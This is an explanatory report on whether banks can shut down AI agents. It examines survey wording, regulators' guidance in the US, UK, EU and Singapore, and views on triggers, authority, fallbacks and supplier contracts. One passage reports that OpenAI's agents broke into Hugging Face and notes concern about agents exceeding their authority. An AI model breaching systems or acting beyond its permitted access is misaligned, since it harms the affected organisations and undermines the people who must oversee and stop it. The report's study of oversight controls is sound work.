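In April 2026 Wolters Kluwer, which sells compliance products and advice to banks, surveyed 230 US banking professionals for its *AI Risk and Governance Index* (2026). They worked at banks of all sizes, and about 61% were directors, vice-presidents or top executives. When asked "In which area of AI incident response is your institution least prepared?", about 38% chose regulatory reporting of AI failures and 34% chose kill-switch protocols. The rest chose one of the other two options, which were putting things right for customers and preparing for attacks on AI systems.

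The first two answers add up to 72%, but respondents could choose only one answer, so the survey cannot show that any bank lacks both. The true share of banks without a kill switch could be far below 34%, because even a bank with excellent plans in all four areas had a weakest one, and the published results show no option for "prepared". The share could also be far above 34%, because a bank with no plans at all could name only one area.

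The result contains some information, because random answers would have given any two options about 50% between them. Bankers apparently consider reporting and stopping weaker than the other two areas, but the result doesn't show how weak.

Wolters Kluwer also counted people rather than banks, and several respondents may work for the same bank. The report does not explain how the company recruited them or whether it weighted their answers. Even for a random sample of 230, the margin of error would be about six percentage points, so the gap between 38% and 34% could be due to chance. About 21 respondents were heads of regulatory reporting or data engineering, one of the largest groups by job. They may know the faults in their own reporting better than those in a shutdown procedure that another team runs.

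The wording changed as the result spread. In a press release of 28 May, Wolters Kluwer (2026) described the 34% as saying that kill-switch protocols "aren't in place". American Banker then presented the bankers' ranking as a count of banks in its headline, *72% of banks lack AI model 'kill switches,' failure reporting*. In August, two Wolters Kluwer employees, Duffus and May (2026), returned to the accurate wording in *Who Is Authorized to Shut Off the Bank’s AI?*, writing that about 72% had named one area or the other as the least prepared.

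The index also doesn't reliably show how many banks use agents. When asked where agents pose the greatest risk, about 13% of respondents answered "no deployment yet", and the report concludes from this that the vast majority of institutions are deploying agents or planning to. But a respondent whose bank has no agents could still have named a risk area, such as lending. In a survey of 148 financial institutions published in February, Wolters Kluwer (2026) found that only about 32% had any AI or machine learning in production.

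### Surveys that ask more directly

The research firm FT Longitude surveyed 300 banking leaders in 31 countries, with sponsorship from the software companies SAS and Microsoft. According to IT-Online's *Banks expect to hand decisions to AI* (2026), 42% of the banks lacked defined kill switches for AI models that cross preset boundaries. This figure is a much closer measure of what the American headline described, although both sponsors sell AI products to banks.

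However, the figure covers all AI models, and only 41% of the banks reported using agents. The banks without a kill switch might include all of those with agents or none of them. A bank that uses AI only to estimate credit losses needs an emergency stop much less than one whose agent approves loans. Only 10% of respondents said AI was making credit or risk decisions on its own at scale, while 76% expected this within five years.

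The best official figures on agents come from the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a joint survey with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA). It covered 196 firms, of which 105 answered the detailed questions about agents. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) gives these results for the 105:

| Use of agents | Share of firms |
|---|---|
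| Any agents deployed | 80% |
| Agents that support human decisions | 80% |
| Agents that act within predefined rules | 46% |
| Agents that need human approval for certain actions | 22% |
| Agents with broad autonomy | 2% |

Another 14% planned to introduce agents within a year. No more than 9%, or about nine firms, expected to use them to execute trades, start payments or approve outcomes for customers, even counting plans for the coming year. An agent stopped halfway through a payment run is therefore still a rare problem among these firms, and most have time to prepare for it. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) notes the regulators' warning that the results describe the firms that took part, not the whole sector.

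DIGIT does not report how many firms could stop an agent. The closest results concern monitoring and suppliers. Of the 105 firms, 94% had firm-wide AI policies or standards, but only around half reported ongoing monitoring, without which a firm may not find out that it should stop an agent. Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026) adds that many firms considered their cloud suppliers critical and hard to replace, but only a minority had tested a plan for leaving them.

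Self-reports are reasonably reliable on whether a bank uses agents, since senior staff usually know. They are much less reliable on whether the bank could stop them, because nobody knows that until someone tries. Before its mistaken share sale in 2022, Citigroup could truthfully have said in a survey that it had hard limits, warning screens and a team watching trades. The survey's sponsor also matters, because a firm answering its own regulator has a reason to appear well controlled, and a company that sells controls has a reason to emphasise what banks lack.

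### What US banks changed after July

Reuters reported in November 2026 that several large and mid-sized US banks were tightening controls on their own agents after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The report, which Hindustan Times carried, cites unnamed banking and industry sources but gives the number who supported each claim.

| What banks are doing | Sources |
|---|---|
| Limiting what agents can reach and separating them from critical systems | 4 |
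| Reviewing kill switches that disconnect an agent and identify any processes it created | 4 |
| Strengthening the barriers between agents and passwords, activity records and security controls | 3 |
| Narrowing agents' credentials and isolating test environments | 2 |
| Limiting how long agents can run and how much work they can do | 1 |
| Testing backup processes for loan processing, fraud detection and financial-crime reviews | 1 |

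These measures are sensible, but "reviewing" a kill switch could mean anything from a meeting to a full rehearsal. The account also doesn't include the number of banks taking any of these measures, so readers can't tell how common they are.

Four sources agree that some banks are reviewing their kill switches, so this is likely true. Readers cannot check whether all four heard the same presentation or advised the same bank, which would make their agreement weaker evidence. Only one source described backup tests, and that source may have been describing one unusually careful bank. But anonymous sources can reveal work that their employers would never announce, and a survey with fixed answers would probably have missed details such as the search for leftover processes.

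The sources said no bank had yet been affected by an incident like the one at Hugging Face. They could speak only about incidents they knew of, and a bank with poor monitoring might miss its own. Their statement still suggests that banks acted on other companies' failures without waiting for one of their own.

### The gap in US guidance

American banks have long had official guidance on model risk, the danger of relying on a faulty calculation. On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, replaced the 2011 version. The new text defines a model as a complex method that uses statistical, economic or financial theory to turn data into "quantitative estimates". It excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving" (OCC, 2026).

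The guidance therefore covers a bank's statistical model for credit scores, but not an agent that reads the score and turns down the customer. This exclusion matters less in practice than it might seem, because the guidance states that banks will not face supervisory criticism for failing to follow it, as Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) explains. Covering agents would have given banks a common reference, but would not have required banks to be able to stop their agents. The law firm Davis Polk notes that the regulators promised a request for information on banks' use of AI "in the near future".

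Supervisors began questioning banks without waiting for new guidance. In October, Reuters reported that the same three regulators were asking banks how they could shut down autonomous systems and what prevented agents from exceeding their authority (Khaleej Times, *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say*, 2026). This report also relies on unnamed sources.

On 4 November the OCC partly filled the gap with a framework for its examiners. National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* lists the framework's considerations, which include procedures to suspend AI systems or reverse harmful actions and ways to keep critical operations running in the meantime. Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026) reports that examiners may look more closely at payment agents and at systems that release payments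 held for suspected fraud. The OCC notes that a simple agent that can start transactions may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts documents. This is the right way to rank agents, because the harm depends more on what an agent can do than on how sophisticated it is.

The OCC's framework creates no new requirements, and the agency told examiners that banks need not use it to assess themselves. Mayer Brown's *The OCC’s Supervisory Framework For “Super Intelligence”* (2026) calls the framework the first AI-specific one from a federal bank regulator and describes its language as largely permissive. An examiner can now ask a national bank to explain how it would suspend a payment agent, but the framework alone gives the examiner no rule to enforce if the answer is poor.

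### What supervisors expect elsewhere

Britain's FCA applies its existing rules to AI instead of writing new ones. Its *AI in financial services* (2026), published in October, gives examples of good and bad practice from its work with firms. The FCA expects escalation triggers, fallback options, stress tests and senior managers who are personally accountable for AI systems, according to The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026). Lewis Silkin's *Building AI The Right Way* (2026) reports that the FCA also encourages firms to keep an inventory of their agents and warns against treating human review as a complete solution.

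National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services* describes firms that deployed AI before deciding who was responsible for it, which left staff with no clear way to raise problems. Another firm built a product on a single model and had to redesign it when the supplier retired the model. An emergency shutdown of the model would have forced the same redesign with no notice.

The FCA also said that its rules on reporting major incidents will extend to significant AI failures and near-misses. This could eventually produce better evidence than surveys, because a near-miss report can record when someone stopped the agent and what happened to its work.

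There is less evidence about banks in the European Union, where the AI Act's oversight duties will not cover most agents in finance. Three people told Reuters that supervisors including the European Central Bank and the Bank of England were pressing banks to improve their recovery plans. These plans cover disruption after a failure, but they do not necessarily specify who may switch off an agent.

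In Singapore, the Monetary Authority brought together the heads of the largest banks in May to discuss cyber risk from AI, and in June the government's technology agency launched a registry to log and monitor agents. Frontier Enterprise's *Do AI agents in banking need a kill switch?* takes this as a sign that regulators now think each agent has an identity that should be recorded. The article recommends giving every agent a named human owner, a written scope, an audit trail and a kill switch, though these are its own proposals and not Monetary Authority rules.

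### A switch, a trigger, a person or a fallback

Practitioners disagree about what banks mainly lack. Sultan Meghji, a former chief innovation officer of the FDIC who now runs a technology consultancy, told American Banker that most institutions have not defined abnormal behaviour, so nobody would use a shutdown switch until the damage was done. His worst case is a model that drifts and makes thousands of slightly wrong or discriminatory decisions a day for months. Staff would have no reason to shut that model down, so a better switch would not help.

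Duffus and May put more weight on authority, arguing that few banks can say who may take a failing system offline and that committees that share responsibility tend to stall when speed matters. They offer no figures, and the index included no question about it. Most firms in the British survey did report formal accountability for AI, usually held by business leaders or executives, but the accountable executive may not be on duty when a system fails at night.

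Sumeet Chabria, a consultant and former Bank of America technology executive, wants banks to rehearse a plan that covers what triggers a shutdown, who can order it, what the fallback is, and who tells the regulator and customers. He says a shutdown switch that a bank has not tested in production "isn't a control". Meghji adds that pulling an AI system out of payments or fraud screening without a fallback is itself an incident, and prefers to slow or constrain the system before stopping it fully.

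All four sell advice or products to banks, and their positions overlap more than they conflict. The most important part depends on the failure. Knight Capital mainly lacked a procedure for disconnecting its router, whereas a credit model that drifts slowly first needs a trigger.

For agents in lending and payments, the fallback is probably the hardest part to supply. A bank can usually revoke an agent's login in minutes and name a responsible person in an afternoon, but replacing the agent's work requires trained staff or older software, with current records, for every process involved. Duffus and May observe that without a fallback the kill switch "exists only on paper", and managers may leave a failing system running, as PauseAI UK also warned.

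The authority to stop an agent is harder to arrange when a supplier runs it. Outside suppliers provided 53% of the AI systems that British firms rated as highly material, and 81% of firms relied on suppliers' assurances and contracts to manage such systems, according to Legal 500. A bank can withdraw an agent's access itself if the agent uses the bank's credentials, but it may only be able to request a stop if the agent runs entirely on the supplier's platform. Duffus and May say older software contracts typically don't give the bank authority to stop the agent. They recommend terms that require suppliers to report incidents promptly and disclose changes to the model. A bank that includes its suppliers in a rehearsal will find out whether they respond.
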